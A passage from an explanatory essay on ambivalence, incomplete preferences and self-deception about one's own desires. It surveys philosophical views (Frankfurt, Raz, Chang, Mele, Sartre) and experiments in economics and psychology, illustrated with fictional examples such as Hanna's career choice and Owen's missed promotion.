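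Finally, her preference may be incomplete. She has seen the accounts and isn't torn or upset, but she doesn't rank either career above the other or consider them equally good, and the bonus wouldn't make her prefer one.

People can be in several of these states at once, and Hanna may not know which of them explains her trouble. But the states call for different help. More facts won't resolve indifference. Flipping a coin is a poor way to decide when she could get the missing information with a phone call.

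### Strong feelings and no feelings

Questionnaires often ask people to rate something on a single scale from dislike to like. Someone with strong positive and negative feelings may choose the midpoint, and so may someone who hardly cares. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. People first rate how positive they feel about the thing, ignoring anything they dislike, and then how negative they feel, ignoring anything they like.

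Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published a way of combining the two ratings in 1995, which psychologists usually call the Griffin formula:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating and N is the negative rating. The first term is the average strength of the feelings, and the second lowers the score when one feeling is stronger than the other.

Suppose Hanna rates her feelings about a legal career as 4 for positive and 4 for negative, on scales from 0 to 4. Her brother, who has never given the law much thought, rates his as 1 and 1. On a single scale, where the two feelings cancel out, Hanna and her brother would both score zero. The formula gives Hanna an ambivalence score of 4 and her brother a score of 1. A friend who likes everything about the law, with ratings of 4 and 0, gets −2.

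When P is the larger rating, the formula simplifies to (3N − P)/2. An extra point of the weaker feeling therefore raises the score by 1.5 points, while an extra point of the stronger one lowers it by 0.5. This makes sense if ambivalence depends mainly on the strength of the weaker feeling. But the formula also awkwardly gives someone with ratings of 4 and 2 a score of 1, the same as Hanna's brother, though she has much more to be torn about.

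The score also matches only moderately how torn people say they feel. Ian Newby-Clark, Ian McGregor and Zanna reported in 2002 that the match is closer when both sides come to mind quickly and together. Hanna could think about the courtroom on Monday and the hours on Thursday, and never feel torn. If an interviewer asks her on either day, she may well give a clear answer.

### Whether a divided will is a defect

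On Harry Frankfurt's view, something would be wrong with Hanna's will if she stayed ambivalent. His theory starts with a 1971 essay that distinguishes first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His best-known example is an unwilling drug addict who wants the drug and also wants to refrain. The addict wants the desire to refrain to move him, and when he gives in, he feels that the craving has beaten him.

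The addict has conflicting desires, but he sides with one of them. In later essays, Frankfurt called people wholehearted when they are settled about which of their desires they stand behind, even if they still feel the pull of others. Sinclair, the smoker who had decided to quit, could be wholehearted about quitting in this sense. Frankfurt used "ambivalence" only for people who are divided in what they stand behind. His 1992 lecture "The Faintest Passion" describes someone who is moved both to commit himself to a career or a person and to hold back, and who regards both tendencies as his own.

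Frankfurt compared ambivalence to a disease because whatever an ambivalent person does, he acts against something he stands for. Frankfurt accepted that staying ambivalent may sometimes be better than the alternatives, but he didn't think anyone could want it for its own sake. He also held that there is no unequivocal answer to what an ambivalent person really wants. If so, Hanna can't find the answer by looking harder, because there won't be one until she takes a side.

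Several philosophers have defended ambivalence against him. Patricia Marino argued in 2011 that valuing things that couldn't possibly exist together need not be irrational or self-undermining. One reason to agree with her is that values often conflict only because of circumstances. If days were twice as long, Hanna could perhaps do both jobs. Nobody would call her will diseased because she lacks the time for both, yet she has to give up just as much as someone whose values could never fit together.

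Logi Gunnarsson's "In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation" (2014) also rejects the ideal of a unified self. D. Justin Coates argued against Frankfurt in 2017 that a lack of wholeheartedness is not evidence of whether a person's will is working properly, and that in many common situations the wholehearted person is the one with the defect.

Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying with his mother, is a good test of Frankfurt's view. If he had left without any reluctance, one might suspect that he didn't care enough about her. Frankfurt could reply that the pupil can choose England wholeheartedly and still grieve. That answers part of the objection, but the pupil may also sincerely go on believing that he ought to be at home. Frankfurt's critics seem right that this belief could be a correct response to his situation, because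 his mother needs him just as much after he has decided. Frankfurt has the stronger case against a pupil who keeps changing his mind and so helps neither his mother nor the Free French.

### A slightly better legal career

Raz used the two careers to argue that options can fail to be equal even when neither is better. Let L be Hanna's legal career, C her career as a clarinettist, and L+ the same legal career with a slightly higher salary. The argument assumes that:

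1. Neither L nor C is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.

If L and C were equally good, anything better than L, including L+, would also be better than C. But by the third assumption, L+ is not better than C. So L is neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good.

The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Most philosophers now apply it to how good the options are, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version about preferences is older. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. In that version, Hanna prefers neither career to the other. She prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one, but still doesn't prefer the better-paid job to the orchestra.

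One objection is that Hanna's options may have an exact ranking that she can't see. The drinker with 1,000 cups of coffee shows how this could happen. Suppose she likes her coffee unsweetened but can't taste a difference of fewer than 60 grains of sugar. She can't tell the cups with 50 and 100 grains apart, so she has no preference between them. She prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 100 grains, but not to the one with 50. Her preferences fit all three steps of the argument, with the 100-grain cup as L, the unsweetened cup as L+ and the 50-grain cup as C. Yet the cups still have an exact ranking, from least to most sweet.

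If someone told the drinker how many grains were in each cup, she could rank the cups. It is hard to say what Hanna would have to learn to rank the jobs. She could spend a year in each and still be unable to rank them. The objection still can't be dismissed, since there may be something she doesn't know about herself, such as how soon she would tire of touring.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

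Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about how the two careers are related. Raz calls them incomparable, meaning that there is nothing positive to say about how good one is relative to the other.

Chang thinks there is a fourth way for things to compare, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang finds it implausible that one small difference in talent could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones. If it can't, every sculptor in the series is comparable with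 Mozart, including Michelangelo. Critics have disputed this assumption, and similar arguments can lead to false conclusions, such as that nobody ever goes bald because losing one hair never makes someone bald.

John Broome offers a third reading, on which "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because the word has no exact boundary. Raz thinks it is false that the legal career is better than the musical one, whereas Broome thinks it is neither true nor false. Broome's main argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. A simpler point in his favour is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so vagueness could explain hard choices without adding a new relation.

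All three readings concern the value of the careers, and Hanna could prefer one career whichever reading is correct. Wlodek Rabinowicz connects value and preference by defining two things as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either to the other. On his account, Hanna might choose law and an equally reasonable friend with the same facts might choose music, without either making a mistake. Careful reflection may therefore never lead her to one correct preference.

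Hanna still has to choose, and can easily end up worse off. Suppose she picks the orchestra, then switches to a legal job slightly worse than the one she turned down, because she can't rank that job below the orchestra either. Later she moves to a slightly worse orchestra for the same reason, and finally pays a fee to get back into the first one. Each step looks reasonable, but she has paid to return to where she started. Unlike the traveller with circular preferences, she never claimed to prefer the legal job or the worse orchestra when she moved. Broome argues that she may change her mind as long as she disowns her earlier choice. Chang argues that Hanna can create a new reason to stay with music by committing herself to it.

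Some people also refuse to compare things even though they are not undecided. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. A researcher who insisted on a price might get a number, but it would misrepresent the person's attitude.

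### Utility functions that disagree

Economists can represent someone like Hanna by giving her several utility functions instead of one. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise it, a person considers p at least as good as q only if all her utility functions agree:

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

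U is the person's set of utility functions, and E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p under one of them, u. If two of the functions rank a pair of options in opposite orders, she doesn't rank the pair. A committee that acts only when its members are unanimous works the same way.

Suppose Hanna scores law 8 out of 10 for pay and 4 for enjoyment, and the orchestra 3 for pay and 8 for enjoyment. One of her utility functions gives pay 60% of the weight, and the other gives it 30%.

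| | Pay has 60% of the weight | Pay has 30% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Law, with pay raised to 9 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Orchestra | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Orchestra, with pay raised to 6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The two functions rank law and the orchestra differently, so Hanna can't rank them. Both functions rank the better-paid legal job above the original, but they still differ on whether it ranks above the orchestra, as in the small-improvement argument. If the orchestra doubles its pay, both rank it above the original legal job, so she prefers the orchestra in that case, even though she can't rank every pair of options.

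The theory also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin will decide Hanna's career. Under one plan, she gets law on heads and the orchestra on tails, each with a small bonus. Under the other, she gets the orchestra on heads and law on tails, with no bonus. It seems obvious that she should take the plan with the bonus. Yet however the coin lands, that plan gives her one career with a bonus instead of the other career without one, which she doesn't consider better. Both plans give her the same chance of each career, so the plan with the bonus has higher expected utility under every one of her utility functions. She can therefore definitely prefer one gamble to the other even though she can't rank the two careers.

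Truman Bewley proposed a related theory in which a person has one utility function but many probabilities. Hanna may think that the orchestra's chance of surviving is somewhere between 40% and 80%, and prefer the orchestra job at 80% but not at 40%. In this theory, the only thing that stops her from ranking the jobs is that she can't settle on a single probability. If she could, she would be able to rank them even without knowing whether the orchestra will survive.

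### Giving people another answer

*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) points out that economists can read people's preferences directly from their choices if those preferences are complete. If preferences have gaps, people who have to choose will still pick something, so their choices may not show what they prefer. Researchers have therefore tried giving participants alternatives to choosing.

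In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone choices involving lotteries at a small cost, and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. But people with complete preferences may also pay to postpone a choice if they expect their mood or circumstances to change.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and his co-authors had people choose between headsets. Some had to choose at once, while others could pay a little to put off a choice until the end of the session, and 35% of those who could defer did. People who were free to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from the textbook model because they sometimes hesitated, not because the choices they did make contradicted each other. There was some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent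 as they went along, without any new information, which modestly supports Plott's idea that people discover their preferences with practice.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly whether they knew their own preferences. In their main experiment, 639 participants compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for instance, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and later choose a gamble for them, ignoring any question they answered with "I don't know".

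Over 50 questions, 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once. But participants gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in about 7% of theirs. They seemed to understand that it differed from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% said they ranked them the same, and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to be indifferent between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "I don't know" when the payoffs were further apart.

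The experiment also separated uncertain beliefs from uncertain tastes. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one gap in their preferences, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37% reported a gap. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people not knowing how much risk they want to take. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that statistics may help someone choose between insurance policies if she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, but not if she doesn't know how much risk she can live with.

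Other estimates vary widely. Nielsen and Rigotti report that about 10% of people showed indecision in experiments from the 1980s in which saying "I don't know" let the experimenter choose for them. In a 2015 study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87% said they were unsure about some choices, though they still had to give a definite answer to each. These figures can't all be estimates of one fixed quantity, because how often people admit to having no preference depends on what they lose by doing so and how difficult the questions are.

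### Changing one's answer on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that people often give different answers to the same question even when they know it is the same. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries. In one part of the experiment, each question came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. They would be paid for only one randomly selected choice, so they couldn't collect several lotteries by varying their answers. Still, 71% of them changed their answer to at least one question.

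The students changed their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better, as with an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a safer lottery that paid between 32 and 56. Indifference is unlikely to explain this. In another pair, which the students saw at widely spaced intervals, the lotteries differed by only half a token on average, but one could never pay less than the other. Only 6% of students changed their answer on that pair, compared with 39% to 51% on each of the hard questions.

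Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well either. Students typically spent seven seconds on a hard question the first time and two seconds on each repetition, which suggests that they had already decided what to do. When asked later, 79% of those who had changed their answers said they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". At least once in the experiment, 29% also paid a token to have a simulated coin choose for them. In later tests, between a third and a half of people switched when the stakes were ten times higher, when the choice was between money now and later, or when it affected what other people received.

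Under expected-utility theory, hedging like this gains nothing. If a student chooses lottery A twice and lottery B once, she has a two-thirds chance of being paid for A, and her expected utility is ⅔u(A) + ⅓u(B). That can't be more than the larger of u(A) and u(B), so she would do at least as well by choosing the better lottery every time.

Hedging makes sense for someone who scores each option with several utility functions and goes by the lowest score. Suppose one function gives A 8 and B 2, and another gives A 2 and B 8. Either option alone has a lowest score of 2, but if she picks each half the time, both functions give the mixture 5. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a theory of this kind. But someone who follows this rule can rank every pair of options, including mixtures, so her changing answers don't prove that her preferences are incomplete. They show only that no single answer represents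 what she wants.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) designed experiments to separate these explanations. About half of their participants made choices that a standard group of theories that assume complete preferences couldn't explain. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the findings as showing that some people randomise because their preferences are incomplete, while others like to randomise.

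Researchers haven't settled how common each kind is. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated Agranov and Ortoleva's result and found that people randomised when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, favoured different options. That sounds much like ambivalence. But Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* attributes most such choices to randomness in how people choose and only a small share to incomplete preferences.

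### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose an interviewer gives Hanna two buttons, marked "law" and "orchestra". If she presses "law", the interviewer records that she prefers law, whatever her reason for pressing it. She may have picked at random, guessed that the orchestra would go bankrupt, or felt slightly more excitement than dread that morning at the prospect of court. She may also have had no preference and pressed the button because she had to press one.

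Asking Hanna again would help only a little. If she switches to "orchestra", she may be indifferent, hedging or unable to rank the two, or she may have read something alarming about law firms. If she were indifferent, a small bonus for law would make her choose it reliably. But to find out whether it does, the interviewer would have to ask many more questions, or let her say that she doesn't know.

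Nielsen and Rigotti measured some of what is lost when people have to rank every pair. Their participants also answered all the questions with only the two ranking options. These forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences people gave when they had all four options. The lack of the other two options explains only part of the difference. A pair that the person had called equal or said she couldn't rank appeared in 29% of the violations, but also in 22% of the consistent choices.

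When they had to choose, participants also contradicted 14% of the preferences they had freely stated. Reversals were most common on the questions that other participants said they couldn't answer, with correlations of 0.80 and above. This suggests that people often have gaps in their preferences that they don't notice. Nielsen and Rigotti calculate that if every reversal counts as a gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. But that figure would be high even if people only made occasional slips. Someone with a 5% chance of pressing the wrong button on each of 50 questions has a 92% chance of doing so at least once.

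Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that a forced choice between simple gambles is usually a fair guide to people's tastes, because people rarely say they don't know which they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti also gave 200 new participants some comparisons with deliberately convoluted or missing payoffs. On the two most convoluted, about half said they didn't know which gamble they ranked higher. If these people had been forced to choose, their answers would have looked the same as everyone else's.

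## Self-deception about desire

Unlike the people who couldn't rank two gambles, Owen has a particular reason to hope for one answer over another. He works in an insurance office where a colleague recently became department head, a job Owen was never likely to get. He tells everyone that he didn't want it, because the head spends all day in meetings, and he believes this. But he used to talk about the job every week, he knows exactly who applied, and he went home early on the day his colleague celebrated.

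Perhaps Owen is right about himself and had a dentist's appointment. But if he wants the job, and believes he doesn't because the truth would hurt, he is deceiving himself. People deceive themselves when they hold a false view, often of themselves, because they are motivated to hold it.

### Two paradoxes

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that this model leads to two paradoxes. The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. A liar believes one thing and gets his victim to believe the opposite, so if Owen lies to himself about wanting the job, he must believe both that he wants it and that he doesn't, which seems impossible. The dynamic paradox concerns how he could get into that state. A liar's plan fails if the victim knows about it, so Owen would have to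 carry out a plan to fool himself without knowing that he was doing so. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

The static paradox is less severe for desires than for beliefs. Owen can want the job while believing he doesn't want it, because only one of these states is a belief. He can also be ambivalent about the job. The paradox returns only if some part of him must also believe he wants it.

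Someone can avoid both paradoxes by deceiving himself over time. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class today. Ike knows this is false, but he expects to believe it when he reads the entry weeks later. Owen could likewise write every evening that he would hate to run the department. But Mele points out that Ike's trick is nothing like ordinary self-deception, and few people who miss a promotion write false diary entries to mislead themselves later.

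### Divided minds and bad faith

Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers must recognise the truth, because otherwise they would have no reason to avoid it. On this view, Owen collects arguments against the job because he realises that he wants it and finds this painful. To make that possible, Davidson proposed a boundary in the mind that keeps Owen from considering the two beliefs together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson firmly denied that the boundary creates separate agents, whereas David Pears was sometimes willing to treat part of a divided mind as something like an agent.

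A mental boundary deals fairly well with the static paradox. People sometimes fail to put their beliefs together, like someone who arranges to meet a friend on Tuesday despite knowing that the friend is away all week. A boundary helps less with the dynamic paradox, because it doesn't explain what keeps the unwelcome belief on its own side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who consider self-deception intentional now generally agree that nobody should invent mental divisions just to explain it.

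Jean-Paul Sartre had raised a similar problem for Freud in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). Freud supposed that a censor keeps unwelcome wishes out of consciousness. Sartre replied that the censor must recognise a wish in order to repress it, and must also hide what it is doing, which moves the problem from the whole person to the censor. The objection damages Pears's agent-like part more than Davidson's boundary, which has no thoughts of its own.

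Sartre's own account describes what he called bad faith. He held that consciousness is undivided and always at least dimly aware of itself. People in bad faith avoid facing the truth by exploiting the fact that they have a past and a character but are also free to change. When a friend asks about the job, Owen may say that he just isn't ambitious, as though ambition were fixed, like height. When she reminds him how ambitious he used to be, he says that was years ago and people aren't bound by their past. Both replies are partly true, and by switching between them he avoids the question of whether he wants the job now. Sartre also thought that people in bad faith decide in advance to be satisfied with weak evidence, so Owen can accept his own reasons without finding them very convincing. The account describes well how evasive people talk, but it is less clear how Owen can be aware of the truth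 and still believe what he says, unless he only half believes it.

### Misreading the evidence

Mele rejects the comparison with lying. In one ordinary sense, to deceive people is simply to cause them to believe something false. Mele once deceived his son in this way by telling him that his keys were on the desk, which Mele himself believed. On his account, Owen needs neither a plan nor a hidden belief. He deceives himself if:

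1. His belief that he doesn't want the job is false.
2. His motives bias the way he treats the evidence.
3. This bias causes the belief.
4. The evidence he has favours the opposite belief.

Mele describes several forms the bias can take. Owen may misinterpret evidence, for example by blaming the heat for his sleepless night before the announcement. He may take his half-hearted application as proof that he wasn't interested, when he was really expecting a rejection. When he thinks about the job, his attention may drift to the meetings. He may ask a department head who hates her work what it is like, but not ask his wife how often he used to talk about it. He can do all this without intending to fool himself.

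Mele supports his account with a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine gives women a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than the men and the women who consumed little. When the article described fairly modest risks, heavy consumers were as convinced as the other women. Years of drinking coffee without ill effects would have given a woman some reason to doubt the milder risks too, so that experience probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, women who felt threatened by the article looked harder for its flaws or read it less carefully. They could do either without first accepting the claim and then talking themselves out of it.

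However, wanting something to be true doesn't always make people believe it. Mele suggests that whether it does depends partly on how bad each mistake seems. As long as Owen can't have the job, he loses little by wrongly believing he doesn't want it. If his boss offered it to him, the same mistake could lose him a career, so he should examine his feelings much more carefully.

Critics think this account leaves out the strain of self-deception. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, tell the true story of a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work. She announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. They ask why she wasn't smug if she merely had a biased belief.

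Mele can answer that the student suspected the truth. Owen, too, can believe that he doesn't want the job, think there is a fair chance that he does, and snap at anyone who brings it up. Suspicion may also explain people who seem to know exactly what to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but won't look at her test results or open her teacher's email. She may seem to know what they contain, but people also leave letters unopened because they fear what might be inside. Mele's account seems the best starting point for Owen because it explains most of his behaviour and assumes the least.

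### Sour grapes

Owen may no longer want the job, though. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the story to discuss how people stop wanting what they can't have, which he called adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person's knowledge, and Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

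If Owen has stopped wanting the job, he is right to say that he doesn't want it. He may still be fooling himself about how bad the job is, or about whether he ever wanted it, but not about what he wants now. He can reach this conclusion by dwelling on the meetings until he judges the job undesirable and then, much as Byrne describes, concluding that he doesn't want it. The conclusion is true if his desire has faded along with his good opinion of the job, but false if it has persisted, like Sinclair's desire for a cigarette.

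The help Owen needs depends on whether he still wants the job. If he does, a friend he trusts could go over the evidence with him, and he might then look for a similar post elsewhere or let himself be disappointed. If he doesn't, the same conversation will only remind him of what he used to want. His firm could instead make promotion a real possibility for people like him, and he might come to want it again. But it isn't obvious that anyone should try to revive the desire, because giving up a hopeless wish may have spared him years of frustration.

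Offering him the job wouldn't show which kind of help he had needed, because the offer might revive a desire he had lost. As with Katherine, what he feels before any offer is better evidence. The desire has probably survived if he still envies the new head and catches himself planning how he would run the department, but probably not if he can listen to her plans with only polite interest.

Philosophers who write about poverty face the same problem with much more at stake. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum discusses women in India who had put up with violence or unequal pay, partly because they had never thought of themselves as entitled to anything better. She argues that people's satisfaction with so little is poor evidence that they have enough. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against concluding too quickly that deprivation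 has distorted what such women want. A woman who eats only after her husband and sons have finished may know that she wants more food but think going without is the best bargain she can get. More food or an income of her own might help her, but a lecture on what she deserves won't. A woman who has stopped wanting more may also need to see that other women live differently.

### A hand in cold water

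Self-deception is hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. In 1979 Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own. When listeners failed to recognise their own voice, their skin often reacted as though they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these listeners held contradictory beliefs. Mele replies that a skin reaction isn't a belief, and that another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the listeners may have been reacting only to the familiarity of a voice.

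In a better-known experiment, Quattrone and Tversky (1984), *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people would cheat on their own medical exam. The researchers had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. Between the two attempts, they told some students that people with a healthier, longer-lived type of heart tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it less well. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance tended to change in whichever direction they thought was healthy, although this could not change the type of heart they had.

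PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 students denied having tried to change their results and nine admitted it. Of those who denied it, 60% (about 17) believed they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% (about two) of those who admitted it. If admitting it were unrelated to what students believed about their hearts, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 6% of the time, so these figures are suggestive at best.

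Quattrone and Tversky thought many of the students believed they hadn't tried to change their results, while unconsciously believing they had. Mele accepts that the students deceived themselves but thinks this can be explained without the unconscious belief. The students wanted good news and thought a change in tolerance would be good news, and this could have influenced how long they held out without their noticing. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she craves her parents' love but sincerely believes she just wants to be a lawyer.

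Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that whatever shifted the students' tolerance must have registered both when they would naturally have stopped and when they did stop. They explain the behaviour as self-signalling, in which people act partly to get good news about themselves. Their model gives the total value of an action x as:

V(x) = u(x) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here u(x) is the ordinary value of the action, such as the discomfort of the water, and θ is a trait that people can't observe directly. The value of learning that one has the trait is v(θ), the probability that one has it given one's action is p(θ | x), and the weight λ is how much such news matters.

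To simplify, let θ be the type of heart, with a healthy one worth 20 points and an unhealthy one worth nothing, and let λ be 1. A student thinks she has a 50% chance of a healthy heart. Ten more seconds in the water would cause her 3 points of discomfort but raise her estimate to 70%, which is worth 4 points, so she holds on. If she realised she had forced the result, she might raise her estimate only to 55%, which is worth 1 point, and she would do better to take her arm out. This fits a remark by Tversky, reported by the Stanford University News Service, that denying one's own effort is "an essential step" towards believing one is healthier.

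Someone who knows what she is doing may still feel compelled to hold on. If stopping early would cut her estimate from 50% to 30%, she saves 4 points by avoiding the bad news. Similarly, Owen may keep saying that he never wanted the job even if he no longer finds it convincing, because stopping would mean admitting something.

The cold-water results may not involve self-deception. Some students may have known they were trying and been too embarrassed to admit it. Others may have felt less pain because they expected to, as patients do after taking a sugar pill. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy accepts that the students sought good signs but considers this a different kind of rationality. He compares them to Calvinists, who believed God had already chosen whom to save but still did good works as a sign that they were among the chosen.

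Later research supports the idea that people can deny their own effort. In an experiment in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to produce good news about the future quality of their skin, while their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The article suggests that people are unsure how much of their behaviour is deliberate and how much is beyond their control, and attribute it to whichever suits them. A precise measure of what they were doing would make this much harder. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested that idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Desires leave plenty of room for this kind of self-deception, because nobody can measure precisely how much Owen wants the job.

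### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a flattering view of themselves by avoiding information about how their choices affect others. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on what they called moral wiggle room. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. When they could see both people's payments, most gave up a little money to give the stranger a fair share. In another version, they could see only their own payments. The option that paid them more might hurt the stranger or might be better for both of them. They could find out which for free by clicking a button. Many took the larger payment without clicking, and the stranger got a fair share less often than when both payments were visible.

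A participant who cared only about money would have taken the larger payment in both versions, while one who cared about the stranger would have clicked the button to see the consequences. Those who were generous when they could see the consequences, but otherwise chose not to look, seem to have wanted to feel fair more than to be fair.

A 2023 meta-analysis of such experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues confirmed that many people avoid the information and that this makes them less generous on average. It also found that participants who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than those who were shown them without having a choice. One would expect this difference if some people who would rather be selfish avoid the information but behave well when they have no excuse. Vu and colleagues take this as evidence that people use ignorance to keep a good opinion of themselves.

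Participants may also skip the button because they are in a hurry, aren't curious, or assume the odds are good enough. Even people who avoid information on purpose aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that someone who would readily admit to ignoring unwelcome evidence is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because she isn't mistaken about herself. A participant who thinks "I'd rather not know" understands her own motives quite well. She deceives herself only if she then believes that she didn't click because the button was unimportant, or that she would have made the same choice whatever it showed.

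### Fooling other people

The biologist Robert Trivers thinks that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars can give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms or a croaky voice. Someone who believes what he is saying has nothing to hide and avoids the mental effort of keeping up a lie. In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel added that people who overrate themselves seem more confident and so get ahead, and that others are less likely to retaliate against someone who didn't know he was misleading them. On this theory, Owen saves face at work because he sincerely tells his colleagues that he never wanted the job.

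The theory has many critics. People are poor at spotting lies, according to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so an ordinary lie would usually have served Owen just as well. Other critics cite evidence that people who often deceive themselves strike others as less trustworthy, and point out that they often fool only themselves. Mele adds that if Owen unconsciously knew the truth, as Trivers supposes, this knowledge might produce its own telltale signs. The theory works better if Owen simply believes something false. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception has no evolutionary purpose and is a by-product of other features of the mind.

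Owen could also simply be lying. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He is mostly interested in politics, where most people may publicly oppose a reform that most privately favour if a vocal minority shames anyone who supports it. Owen would be falsifying his preference if he told his colleagues he didn't want the job, to avoid their pity, but told his wife how much he had wanted it.

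Privacy helps with this problem, and one way to provide it is a list experiment. Half of the staff at Owen's firm receive four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The rest receive the same four statements plus "I wanted to be department head". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of the staff wanted the job, though nobody has had to admit it. Owen can safely count the fifth statement if he has been lying to his colleagues, but if he has been deceiving himself he will leave it out, because he thinks it is false.

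People who falsify their preferences can also change what they say quickly when it becomes safe. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Once some people spoke out, others who had privately agreed with them found it less risky to join in. Self-deceived people can't join in so easily, because they first have to find out what they want. The difference may fade with time, though. Like the people who wrote essays against their own opinions, Owen may come to believe what he keeps telling his colleagues.

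### Why sincerity isn't enough

An interviewer who suspects that Owen is hiding something could promise him anonymity, word the question carefully and ask him to be honest. But if Owen is deceiving himself, he will still say that he doesn't want the job, because an honest answer reports what he believes about his desires, and that belief is wrong. Asking again may strengthen it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people treat their own statements as evidence, reasoning that they wouldn't have said something if it weren't true, so each time Owen repeats his answer, he gains another reason to believe it.

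More aggressive questioning has its own risks. Owen may really not want the job, but an interviewer who takes every denial as proof of a hidden desire can never find out that she is wrong. She might even persuade him that he wants it. People sometimes deceive themselves into believing things they wish were false, like a jealous husband who becomes convinced, on little evidence, that his wife is having an affair. An anxious person could become convinced of an unwelcome desire in a similar way.

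The interviewer would do better to ask Owen what he did and felt at the time, before he had an explanation to defend, and to check his answers with people who know him. She could also make the truth less painful by telling him, if it is true, that the panel thought well of him and that another department will soon need a head. He would then have less to lose by admitting that he was disappointed, and more reason to be right about what he wants, since a mistake could lead him to pass up the next post.

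## Wanting something, enjoying it and predicting enjoyment

Suppose Owen's firm does find him another department to run. He says he wants the job, and this time he is right. He can't stop thinking about it, and he gets excited when the personnel office calls. He also expects to enjoy the work. Nobody knows yet whether he will enjoy it after a winter of budget meetings.

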